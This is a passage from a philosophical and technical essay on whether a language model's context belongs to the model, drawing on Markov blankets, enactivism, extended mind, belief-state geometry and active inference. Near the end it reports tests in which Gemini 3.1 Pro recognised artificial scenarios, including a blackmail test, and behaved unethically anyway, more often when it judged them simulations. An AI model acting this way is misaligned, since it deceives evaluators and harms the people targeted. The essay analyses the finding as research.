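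Shao and colleagues report that giving a model control over its context led to 11.4% higher accuracy than the best alternative on a research task with many documents, with 21.5% less computation. Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's score on the same task from 28.8% to 42.5%. A system that summarised automatically came within 0.4 points of that score after the same training, but used more computation. In that comparison, control over the context mainly saved computation and hardly improved the model's answers.

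These edits remove one reason for calling the context a passive buffer, since the model can now select and transform the context's contents. But the model makes the edits by issuing commands to change a file, which looks like acting on an environment. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case, in which a Scrabble player rearranges letter tiles to find a word, and they count the rearranging as part of thought rather than action. A model that rewrites its notes could also be described either way, and how the software carries out the edit doesn't determine which description is right.

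Other systems place the boundary of the environment differently. *Memory as Action* (2025) trains a model to treat changes to its context as actions, and reports that this cut the average context length by 51%. *Editing as Language* (2026) adds editing operations to the model's vocabulary, so the model writes them inline with ordinary text. In *Continuous Context Management* (2026), the model updates a compact memory with every action, and the software builds the next context from that memory and the newest observation. The memory is naturally classed as working state and the observation as sensory input, so a single label for the whole context would hide the difference.

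Shao and colleagues also offer an optional way to save computation, which undermines part of the case for treating the transcript as working state. It keeps the old activations for any text that survives an edit, and it reduced computation on the server by 35% without lowering performance. These activations can still depend on the deleted text, as they can when a full window drops its oldest tokens, so erasing the text no longer erases everything the model was working with. Users can't type into the leftover activations, so the case for calling them internal is stronger than it is for the transcript.

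## Whether a Markov blanket can settle where a system ends

If Markov blankets marked where things end, we could quickly decide whether the context belongs to a language model. The argument would go like this:

1. A system ends at its Markov blanket.
2. The tokens are a Markov blanket between a language model's activations and the world.
3. So the model ends at its tokens.

The second premise is true of a transformer if "the tokens" means the whole context and the weights are fixed. The conclusion would then make the transcript the model's boundary, rather than a memory inside the model or a notebook outside it. But the phrase "its Markov blanket" implies that each system has exactly one, and the second premise establishes only that the tokens are a Markov blanket. The conclusion follows only if the model has no other blanket, or if there is a non-mathematical reason to choose the tokens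 over the others.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Philosophers have used the same kind of argument to say where minds and organisms end. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that this conflates two kinds of blanket. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that a researcher has chosen, such as the cold-evening diagram. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world, where an agent's senses and actions meet its surroundings. A proof about a diagram establishes only a Pearl blanket. To establish a Friston blanket, we also have to show that the diagram divides the system where it is really divided, and that the nodes labelled "internal" make up an agent. Theorems about conditional independence can't show either of these, because both are claims about the world.

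The Markov blanket in Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) depended on choices he made as the modeller. He simulated particles moving through a fluid and affecting one another through short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces. Once they had settled into a clump, he recorded which particles affected which electrochemically. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles "internal" and found their blanket by tracing their parents, their children and the children's other parents. The blanket particles surrounded the eight, rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he gave no reason for ignoring the mechanical forces, and that it is unsurprising that the blanket surrounded the internal particles when forces act only between neighbours. He also had to choose the internal particles before he could find their blanket, so he could not have used the blanket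 to decide which particles were internal.

Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows how the rule can go wrong. The motor neurons in the spinal cord fire when a doctor's hammer strikes the knee, but the patient's brain can also make them fire. If we call the brain's command internal, the neurons' firing is its child and the hammer is the child's other parent, so the rule makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary. If we call the spinal neurons internal instead, their child is the leg's movement, and anyone who kicks the leg becomes part of the boundary.

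The rule gives equally odd results for a transformer. The activations have the context and the weights as parents and the sampled token as a child. The token's other parents are the random draw and any grammar that restricts the output. Applied mechanically, the rule puts all of these on the boundary, with the weights among the sensory states. The tokens form a blanket by themselves only if we hold the weights fixed, and to conclude that the model ends there, we also have to count the weights as part of the model. That choice is sensible, but in making it we assume what the model consists of, which the argument was meant to establish.

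Bruineberg and colleagues stress that scientists choose the simplest diagram that accounts for their data, so someone who has only brain scans can't draw single neurons. A transformer is an easier case in one respect, because we know its computation exactly, but we can still draw accurate diagrams of it at several scales, each with its own blankets. Someone who has only chat logs would draw tokens, someone with access to the running program would add layers, and a chip designer could draw voltages.

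### Blankets between the layers

The second of these diagrams contains a large number of blankets. Write *h*<sub>0</sub> for the lists of numbers that represent the tokens in the context, and *h<sub>k</sub>* for everything that layer *k* passes on, at all positions. With the weights fixed, each layer computes its output from the output of the layer below:

$$h_0\rightarrow h_1\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow h_k\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow h_L .$$

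Once we know *h<sub>k</sub>*, we can calculate everything above it without looking at anything below it. Therefore

$$p(h_{<k},h_{>k}\mid h_k)=p(h_{<k}\mid h_k)\,p(h_{>k}\mid h_k),$$

which is the definition of a Markov blanket.

A toy model might have three layers. The first registers whether the text mentions cold and whether it mentions going out, each of which is true half the time, independently of the other. The second registers whether both are true. The third outputs "coat" if they are and "shirt" if they aren't. The third layer's output shares 0.81 bits with the first layer's, since "coat" implies that both are true. But if we know the second layer's output, the third layer's adds nothing to what we know about the first layer's.

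The blanket has to include the layer's output at every position. Layers mix information across positions, so if only the output at "warm" were fixed, the text could still affect higher layers through the other positions. The program computes all of these outputs anyway. In a model with 80 layers, the output of each of the first 79 separates the text from the layers above it, which gives 79 blankets inside the model.

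We can even find sensory and active states there. If we call layers 30 to 49 internal, the output of layer 29 sensory and the output of layer 50 active, then everything else is external, including the other layers, the transcript and the user. The internal layers receive information only from layer 29 and influence the rest only through layer 50. External states don't directly influence the output of layer 50, and internal states don't directly influence the output of layer 29. The output of layer 50 also affects which token the program samples, and that token returns through the lower layers at the next step, which forms a loop.

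The first premise implies that these twenty layers are a system that ends at layers 29 and 50. Someone could accept this and say that the world contains far more systems than we usually count. But then we can't tell from a blanket around the activations whether the language model includes its context, because the blanket might bound one of these other systems instead.

Bruineberg and colleagues find a similar shift in the literature on organisms. They quote a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others that first presents Markov blankets as "a result of the system's dynamics" and later writes of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". If researchers can place blankets around anything from a cell to a society, they are choosing the boundary according to their own interests. A defender could reply that a general theory of agents need not give each agent only one boundary, and that choosing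 a scale for a good reason is not arbitrary. This is fair, but the reason must then come from something other than the blanket.

Timing might provide a criterion for where the system ends. Hesp (2022), in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, argues that blankets emerge from local interactions between subsystems that are separable in time. All 80 of the model's layers finish within a fraction of a second, while a user may take a minute to reply, so a criterion based on speed would ignore possible boundaries between layers. But the model's tokens also appear within fractions of a second, so the largest difference in speed is between the user and the whole writing process, including the growing reply. This criterion would therefore favour counting at least the model's own recent text as internal, contrary to the conclusion that the model ends at its tokens.

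### Boundaries that a system produces

Even if each system had only one Markov blanket, that blanket might not be the kind of boundary that matters for living things. Enaction is an approach in cognitive science that starts from how organisms produce and maintain themselves. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer respond to claims that a Markov blanket describes this process.

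Di Paolo and colleagues take their standard from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and thereby sets itself apart from its surroundings. A crystal that forms in a solution persists, but it doesn't regenerate the processes that produced it. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that Friston's systems are like the crystal. Once such a system has reached its steady state, nothing in the mathematics requires any part of it to be rebuilt, and the blanket is assumed to be present.

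Di Paolo and colleagues use a more general concept, operational closure, for networks in which every process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. In an organism this dependence is precarious, meaning that the processes would run down without one another. But the network may be open to influences that no boundary mediates. Gravity and radiation act directly on the inside of a cell, and the cell usually survives. A system can therefore be operationally closed without having a Markov blanket. They add that a cell membrane is part of the network, not its edge. The immune system that some single-celled organisms use against viruses is also part of the network, though it doesn't look like a boundary.

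Text generation in a language model has a kind of closure, because each run through the layers needs the tokens that earlier runs produced, and each new token needs a run through the layers. But these processes are not precarious. If they stop, the weights and the transcript remain on a disk, and the program can resume a year later. If someone deletes a sentence from the transcript, the program continues without it, and generating text does not repair a broken chip. By the enactive standard, a language model has no boundary of its own, because software and people maintain its context, as they do the server.

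An enactivist would also deny that a conversation gives the model a history in the full sense. Di Paolo and colleagues reserve the word "history" for changes in what a system can do, including changes in the variables and laws needed to describe it. They give the example of an infant who goes from crawling to walking. A steady state can't accommodate such a change, because its distribution stays the same. With fixed weights, the rule that produces the text doesn't change during a conversation, even if the text never repeats. The rule changes only when the developers train the model.

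Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, contrasts living systems with machines on similar grounds. Organisms continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so she denies that they have stable Markov blankets. If she is right, the concept fits a transformer better than it fits the organisms for which Friston adopted it, since a transformer's blanket follows from a fixed program and needs no upkeep.

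The enactive objection defeats the claim that anything with a blanket is a self-maintaining agent, but it is less effective against more modest uses of the first premise. A pocket calculator doesn't produce its own case, but we can still say where it ends. Someone who wants to know which parts of a chatbot a company must secure, or which text a model can use, doesn't need a boundary that the chatbot made itself.

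### Fixed, shifting and extended boundaries

Philosophers who accept that blankets mark the boundaries of minds disagree about where those boundaries are. Jakob Hohwy holds that the mind has a principled boundary at the senses. In the passages that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, he describes the internal states as the agent's model and everything beyond the blanket as hidden causes that the agent has to infer. He identifies the mind with what happens within the blanket. He also says that if the blanket breaks down, the evidence for the model's existence disappears, and so does the agent.

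On this view, a language model would probably end where the text enters it. The activations are computed from the context, so the context isn't hidden from them, but what the user knows is. The transcript would therefore be a sensory surface, and the model's mind, if it had one, would be in its activations and weights. Hohwy's criterion supports the original argument if we have already decided that the agent is the whole stack of layers. If we instead take the agent to be layers 30 to 49, the same criterion makes the text a hidden cause.

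Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accepts that agents have such boundaries but denies that a biological agent has only one or that it stays fixed. He therefore sees no conflict between Markov blankets and the extended mind. For a language model, this view would allow several boundaries at once, such as one around the layers and another around the layers plus the context. When an agent starts keeping a notes file and consulting it before every step, a larger boundary that includes the file might form, then dissolve when the agent stops. Clark can thus accept the 79 blankets between the layers. However, on his view the second premise no longer leads to the conclusion, because a model that has a blanket at its tokens may have another one further out.

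Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, offer Markov blankets as precise criteria for settling the dispute over extended minds. They start from the commonsense idea that a mind's boundaries lie at perception and action, and conclude that these boundaries are nested, at several scales, and sometimes take in items from the environment. A language model's context is a good candidate for such an item. If perception happens when a user's message arrives and action happens when the reply goes out, everything between them is inside, including the model's notes to itself. If perception instead happens whenever the program feeds text to the first layer, and action whenever it samples a token, the same notes are outside. We therefore have to know where a language model perceives and acts before we can apply the criterion, but we wanted to use the blanket to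 find that out.

Marco Facchin makes a general version of this complaint, arguing that using Markov blankets to decide whether minds extend is circular and doesn't help with the question. On his view, whether someone draws the blanket around the transcript depends on whether they already take it to be part of the model or an external notebook. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, agree with the main claims of Bruineberg and colleagues but want a more forceful critique. They argue that neither Pearl's version of the blanket nor Friston's is enough to tackle the debate about extended minds. By that reasoning, we could know every conditional independence in a transformer and still not know whether its context is part of it. We would also need an account of what makes something part of a thinking process, such as one based on the role the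 transcript plays when the model adds up the prices of a coat and a hat.

Ramstead and colleagues, who use the name Bayesian mechanics for theories built on the free-energy principle, reply most directly to Bruineberg's group. They say the principle makes no metaphysical claim about what things really are. It starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and applies to whatever fits that definition. They also reject the charge of confusing the model with the world. In their account, modelling occurs at two levels. The scientist models a system, and the best scientific model treats the system as if it were itself modelling its surroundings.

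This answers the charge of confusion, but it changes the first premise. "A system ends at its Markov blanket" is now a definition, so showing that it also applies to twenty layers of a transformer does not refute it. Ramstead and colleagues accept this generality and say that the principle covers stones as well as human beings. It is then true by definition that a model ends at its tokens, but also that a slice of the model ends at layers 29 and 50. Neither conclusion settles whether the context is part of whatever perceives or acts. Ramstead and colleagues have in this respect retreated from the 2019 paper, which called its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological".

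They also argue that we can't meaningfully distinguish a system that performs inference from one that only looks as if it does, unless we break its blanket. Scientists have only their measurements and must infer what lies behind another system's boundary. This is a serious limitation when studying a brain. With a language model, however, researchers can stop the program after any layer, copy every activation and run the same context again. They still have to interpret the activations, but they can read them directly, whatever the tokens separate statistically.

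### Leakage across a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch treats being a Markov blanket as a matter of degree, whereas the accounts so far treated it as all or nothing. He wants a definition that covers cell membranes, fences and national borders, none of which is perfectly sealed. He builds on Pearl's diagrams, partly because he finds it hard to tell from Friston's writings what counts as a decision or an action.

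Critch divides the world into the environment, the "viscera" inside a living system, and a boundary with an active and a passive part. The active part is the set of features that the viscera mainly control, and the passive part is the set that the environment mainly controls. These correspond to external, internal, active and sensory states, so we can write them as η, μ, *a* and *s*. He then defines two kinds of leak. Infiltration is information from the environment that reaches the inside or the active boundary without first appearing in the passive boundary:

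$$\mathrm{Infil}=\mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((\mu_{t+1},a_{t+1});\,\eta_t \,\big|\, \mu_t,a_t,s_t\big).$$

Exfiltration is information from the inside that reaches the environment or the passive boundary without first appearing in the active boundary:

$$\mathrm{Exfil}=\mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((s_{t+1},\eta_{t+1});\,\mu_t \,\big|\, a_t,s_t,\eta_t\big).$$

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the steps, such as taking their average or maximum. If both quantities are zero, information enters and leaves only through the proper channels. Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because small leaks are allowed, and directed because it has separate channels for incoming and outgoing influence.

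Memory usually breaks a same-moment blanket, but Critch's formula measures leaks at each step and also conditions on the present internal state, so remembering what was learned legitimately does not count as a leak. In the example of the eight door codes, if we count the context as internal, the latest token, "OK", leaves up to 3 bits unexplained. Infiltration is still zero, because the code was already inside and no new information has bypassed the boundary.

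An edited transcript does produce a leak. Suppose a user tosses a coin to decide whether to change "jacket" to "swimsuit" in the model's reply. With the tokens as the boundary, 1 bit infiltrates at that step. If nothing else leaks in a 1,000-step conversation, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step and the maximum is 1 bit. The average is useful for describing a typical step, but it makes the boundary look almost perfect. The maximum is more useful for protecting the model's reply from tampering, because a single failure is enough to raise it.

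The result also depends on the division, since infiltration is again 1 bit if we count the context as internal but zero if we count it as external. We can't solve this by choosing the division with the least leakage, because infiltration is also zero for layers 30 to 49 in an undisturbed run and for the universe as a whole, which has no environment. We can use Critch's measure to assess how tight a boundary is only after we have proposed one.

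The amount of exfiltration also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a model picks one of eight equally likely passwords in its private reasoning, and the company's monitoring program reads it there. If the context is internal, 3 bits have leaked past the boundary. If the tokens are the boundary, the password was already in an active state, so nothing has leaked.

Critch's definition of a living system requires low leakage, and it also requires the boundary and the viscera to make decisions that perpetuate the arrangement. This second condition would exclude the slice of layers, but probably an ordinary chatbot too. A chatbot's output has little effect on whether its activations stay separate from the world, because the software enforces that separation whatever the model writes. An agent that manages its own context and guards its instructions against tampering would come closer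 to meeting the condition.

The same condition lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Single-celled organisms called paramecia sometimes open up to each other to exchange DNA. If each opens by its own decision, he counts this as a crossing but not a violation. Likewise, a user might edit a model's draft directly, either at the model's request or without being asked. The edit could carry the same number of bits in both cases, so the amount of leakage would not show whether the model had requested it.

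*Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* reports a different difficulty, raised by Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes in a particular diagram, but agents move, and if we don't know where an agent will be, we don't know which nodes will form its boundary. The post later acknowledges that the argument unnecessarily assumed that the blanket has to fit neatly into a causal diagram. In a language model, this problem affects the hardware more than the text. A company may move a conversation from one server to another between two messages, so no fixed set of chips remains its boundary, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

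A comment on *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* suggests that Critch perhaps shouldn't have used the term "Markov blanket", because he cares about approximate information boundaries rather than the exact property. The approximate version is useful for a transformer because real servers leak a little information when they process requests in batches. Critch's formula would measure this as a small infiltration, and the boundary could still hold approximately. However, the formula counts all bits equally, whether they concern the server's load or a user's secret.

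Both quantities also depend on which histories of the world we consider probable. If no user ever edits a transcript, the measured infiltration from editing is zero, whether the transcript is locked or every user has an edit button. To tell these cases apart, we would have to include conversations in which someone tries to change the model's words.

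## Next-token prediction as both perceiving and acting

We can find a boundary without knowing whether anything perceives or acts across it. In active inference, perception and action both serve to keep surprisal low, and a language model likewise uses the same calculation for the text it reads and the text it writes. This suggests that next-token prediction may already be active inference, with the model perceiving when a token arrives from outside and acting when the program samples one.

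### One distribution for reading and writing

Suppose a model has written "It is ten below, so put on a" and gives "coat" a probability of 0.7, "hat" 0.2 and "scarf" 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats (the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms). Weighted by how often sampling draws each word, the average surprisal is

$$0.7\times0.36+0.2\times1.61+0.1\times2.30\approx0.80\text{ nats}.$$

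Suppose the user types a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01. The token's surprisal is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. The calculation that generates the model's own words therefore also measures how unexpected other people's words are.

Supporters of this reading also find something like desires in the model. In one example, a model writes a history of human tool use while an outside process occasionally inserts odd tokens. The model reads each insertion and continues in a way that makes the text likely again. On this view, likely sequences play the role of a desired state, as 37°C does for a body, and an odd token is like a cold draught. If the insertions always concern bronze, the text settles on the Bronze Age, which fits both the model's predictions and the insertions.

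*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) supports part of the comparison. Kenny describes actions as fulfilling predictions of future sensations, and holds that an organism has to predict those sensations in much the same way as language models predict text. But a language model bases its predictions on the text so far and the statistics of language, while an organism also requires its future sensations to stay within the range that suits its body.

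A word-frequency table can also give "coat" a probability of 0.7 after "put on a", but nobody would say it perceives the cold or wants a coat. For next-token prediction to count as both perceiving and acting, a language model's activations would have to encode beliefs about the hidden causes of its text, and its probabilities would have to work as preferences.

### Beliefs about hidden causes

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers. They generated the training text with hidden Markov models, simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, producing sequences such as 011010010.

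Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where the process is in its cycle. At first, each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3. If a 1 appears, it is either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the probability that the random digit comes next rises to 2/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the next digit is certain to be 0.

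The general rule for this updating is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Here η lists the current probabilities of the hidden states, and *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> contains the probability of each move that emits token *x*. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues call η the belief state.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the second digit after 01 is always 0, while the second digit after 10 has only a 1/4 chance of being 0. A predictor that kept only the next-token probabilities could not distinguish these cases.

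The transformers received the tokens but never the hidden states. After training, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to try to recover the belief states from the residual stream, where every layer adds to a list of numbers at each position. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the activations. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the pairing of belief states and texts, the recovered pattern shrank to a point, so the regression had not imposed the fractal on the data.

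Another process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these belief states in the activations with the true distances, and found an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token predictions, the *R*² was 0.31. The activations therefore preserved distinctions that made no difference to the next-token probabilities, although for this process Shai and colleagues had to combine all the layers to find them.

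To the extent that activations encode the Bayesian belief state, the KL term in free energy is close to zero, as active inference requires of perception. The belief state organises the information already in the tokens into probabilities for hidden causes, without adding to it.

### From toy processes to ordinary text

These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. They did not show how a transformer updates its beliefs. Bayes's rule in the form above takes one token at a time, but a transformer processes many positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention, the part of a layer that mixes information across positions, carries out a partial, parallel version of the update.

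Ordinary text has many hidden causes at once, such as the weather, the user's mood and the language of the conversation. A joint belief about all of them quickly becomes too large to store. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about them varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10, and the trained transformer used about 10. Early in training, transformers tended to represent the beliefs separately even when this made their predictions less accurate.

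In a conversation, the causes also influence one another. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two simulated agents, each of which took the other's output as its input. A regression recovered a separate belief about each agent almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the encoded belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes's rule would give for the new belief, so the predictions depended on the encoded belief. Such replacements did not work well for some other processes. The transformer also only observed the two agents, whereas a chatbot writes one side of its conversation, which raises a causal objection to treating its own words as evidence.

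In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models not trained on such processes. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A regression could then recover the belief states, with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and the model. Replacing the beliefs encoded at the last ten positions, especially in the last third of the layers, shifted the output towards the predictions implied by the new beliefs.

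A belief state determines the next-token probabilities, so replacing it can also change them. Balcells and colleagues partly separated the two by changing beliefs in ways that left the next prediction unchanged, and they could recover these changes from later layers. It is unresolved whether this extra information affects predictions further ahead. The experiments also tested real models only on artificial processes.

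*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction usually stayed the same but occasionally changed to a neighbouring one on a ring. A new transformer trained only on this text encoded the ideal belief about the current direction with an *R*² of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text that jumped between the eight directions without regard to the ring, reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from information about the eight directions themselves, and only a small part from information about their order. The gap disappeared for text before the first change of direction, where the order could not have helped.

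Nobody knows the correct belief states for natural text, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for the geometric shape that beliefs should have and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, the combined features predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three random groups used for comparison. Only one of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also scored higher than the random groups when Levinson used it to steer the model. Levinson calls these findings preliminary.

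The comparison between next-token prediction and perception is therefore well supported for small transformers and artificial processes, and partly supported for larger models that read artificial sequences. For a chatbot discussing the weather, it is still mostly a hypothesis. Even if it holds there, the hidden cause that best explains "ten below" might be a cold evening or a user writing a story.

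### Low surprisal and the dark room

One objection to saying that the model minimises surprisal is that its weights are fixed during generation, so a surprising token from the user causes no learning. A supporter can reply that brains also work on two timescales, updating their beliefs about the current situation within moments but learning more slowly, and that a language model's activations could do the fast part. This reply works well for perception, but it doesn't show that the model acts to reduce surprisal, because the program draws each token without any step to make it less surprising.

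In the example of the coat, hat and scarf, a program minimising surprisal would always choose "coat", which would lower the average surprisal from 0.80 nats to 0.36. Over a longer text, this policy runs into the dark-room problem. The program would write something repetitive, which is a text generator's equivalent of sitting in a dark, quiet room.

Suppose ordinary text has an average surprisal of 0.80 nats per token, so a typical passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about e<sup>−80</sup>. A passage that repeats "coat" 100 times might have a surprisal of 3 nats for each of the first ten tokens, but only 0.01 for each of the other 90, once the pattern is clear. Its total surprisal is 30.9 nats, or a probability of about one in 26 trillion. It is therefore far more likely than any particular ordinary passage, so a generator that searched for the least surprising text would choose it.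 Programs that always take the most probable token can get stuck repeating a phrase. Sampling almost never produces the "coat" passage because there are about e<sup>80</sup> ordinary passages, which together have nearly all the probability.

Sampling does minimise a related quantity, the KL divergence between the way the program chooses words, *q*, and the model's probabilities, *p*. This divergence is the average surprisal minus the entropy of *q*, which measures how varied the choices are:

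$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q[-\ln p]-H(q).$$

| Way of choosing the word | Average surprisal | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "coat" | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All three words equally often | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.32 |

Sampling has higher surprisal than always writing "coat", but its divergence is zero. Kenny proposes a similar divergence as the single objective for perception and action. For perception, it equals variational free energy. For action, it differs from a form of expected free energy by a term involving entropy. It is therefore more accurate to describe perception and action as both minimizing divergence than as both minimizing surprisal.

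Any program that samples from a distribution passes the zero-divergence test, because its outputs follow that distribution. Even a program that emits random letters passes. Zero divergence shows that text sampled from a language model follows the model's probabilities, but not that those probabilities represent the model's preferences.

### Choosing by expected free energy

In most versions of active inference, an agent scores courses of action, or policies, by their expected free energy. A common form of the score for a policy π is

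$$G(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[-\ln p(o\mid C)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big],$$

and the agent favours policies with low scores. The first term is the average surprisal of the expected observations *o*, measured against the agent's preferences *C*. The second is the information that those observations would provide about the hidden state *s*.

Suppose an assistant can either recommend a coat or ask "Will you be walking or driving?", and it considers only the user's next message. Its preferred distribution gives "thanks" a probability of 0.6, a complaint 0.1, and the answers "walking" and "driving" 0.15 each. Recommending the coat leads to thanks or a complaint with equal probability, and neither reveals how the user will travel, so the score is just the expected surprisal, 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.41. Asking leads to an answer with a surprisal of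 1.90, but if walking and driving are equally likely, the answer also provides 0.69 nats of information, which lowers the score to 1.20. The assistant chooses the lower score, so it asks. Without the information term, it would recommend the coat.

The program samples the reply one word at a time, perhaps starting with "Wear" or "Will", without making this comparison. A base model may still ask the question, because people in its training text often ask before giving advice. It can therefore behave like an agent that seeks information, even if it never estimates the value of that information. A model that writes private reasoning may compare the two replies in words before it answers, but nothing requires it to weigh them by the formula.

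*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) proposes using the language model as a world model within a separate framework that compares policies by expected free energy and chooses among them. Wen's example is a laboratory assistant that notices a sample turning acidic during a test. An agent told only to finish quickly might add a strong base at once and cause a dangerous splash. An agent that preferred to avoid spills and protect the enzymes would measure the acidity first, then add the base slowly. If a language model needs this framework to plan, then next-token prediction by itself supplies only part of active inference.

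Kenny argues that active inference doesn't need expected free energy. In his version, the agent infers its future states and sensations the same way it infers hidden causes in the present, by minimising a single divergence. If he is right, lacking a separate score for policies doesn't disqualify a language model. But Kenny's agent still needs predictions shaped by what is good for it, and nothing in the statistics of human writing requires this of a language model's predictions.

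### Predictions that make themselves true

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit a desire. In a room at 20°C, a thermometer that shows 18°C is wrong and its reading should change, but if a thermostat is set to 18°C, the room should change. Active inference represents both beliefs and desires as probabilities, so someone who applies the theory has to say which probabilities have which direction of fit.

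During training, a base model's prediction clearly works like a belief. If the model predicted "coat" and the human author wrote "hat", training changes the weights to fit the text. During generation, the program adds a token to fit the probabilities, which makes the prediction look more like a desire. But a desire for a warmer room can go unmet for hours, whereas a sampled token always matches the draw, so the model has no mismatch to correct.

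The history of tool use seems to provide such a gap, because outside insertions push the text away from what the model would have written. But the model predicts what comes next given the insertion. If human writers usually return to their subject after a slip, the model will probably do the same, and if they usually turn the slip into a joke, it may continue the joke. With the insertions about bronze, the model adapts the history to fit them. A feverish body, by contrast, keeps its expectation of 37°C. A base model has learned what writers tend to do, but it has no particular outcome that it keeps restoring against the evidence.

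The post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines actions and goals as special kinds of belief, so that they no longer need a separate direction of fit. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system believes it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it reliably makes the hand move. A goal is something the system expects to happen and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the system's actions, and "I will freeze" is not one because the system doesn't expect it.

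By the first definition, every emitted token is a candidate action. If the model raises the probability of "hat" from 0.2 to 0.5, the program will write "hat" more often. The same is true of a badly trained model or a generator of random letters, so the definition is informative only for systems that can represent their own predictions. The post restricts it to such systems, and separates actions from their consequences by picking out the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that forms a Markov blanket between the system's other beliefs and whatever carries out its actions.

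Long-term goals don't yet fit the definition, since a young athlete may want an Olympic medal but think it unlikely. The post suggests that such a goal may be a bias so robust that other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adapt to it. This is close to the expectation of 37°C, and it brings back the distinction between predictions that change with evidence and those that don't.

The post's main evidence is Google DeepMind's tests of its model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It was more likely to behave unethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, and less likely when it suspected a trap. According to the post, a language model has no reward or utility function and continues in whatever way makes the situation most coherent. In one case, Gemini recognised a test about blackmail and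 wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." These results are suggestive, but they also fit other explanations. For example, a model that had learned to win games might make the same choices when it thought it was playing one.

### Reward training as inference

Post-training can give a model's probabilities something closer to the fixed preferences that a base model lacks. One common form of reinforcement learning rewards whole replies and adds a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from the base model. Write *p*(*x*) for the base model's probability of reply *x*, *q*(*x*) for the new probability, *r*(*x*) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

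$$\mathbb E_q[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

To find the best *q*, define a new distribution

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*x*) = β ln *p*\*(*x*) − β ln *p*(*x*) + β ln *Z*. If we substitute this for the reward, the terms containing *p* cancel, and the objective becomes

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

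The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best choice is therefore *q* = *p*\*, the base probabilities multiplied by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescaled.

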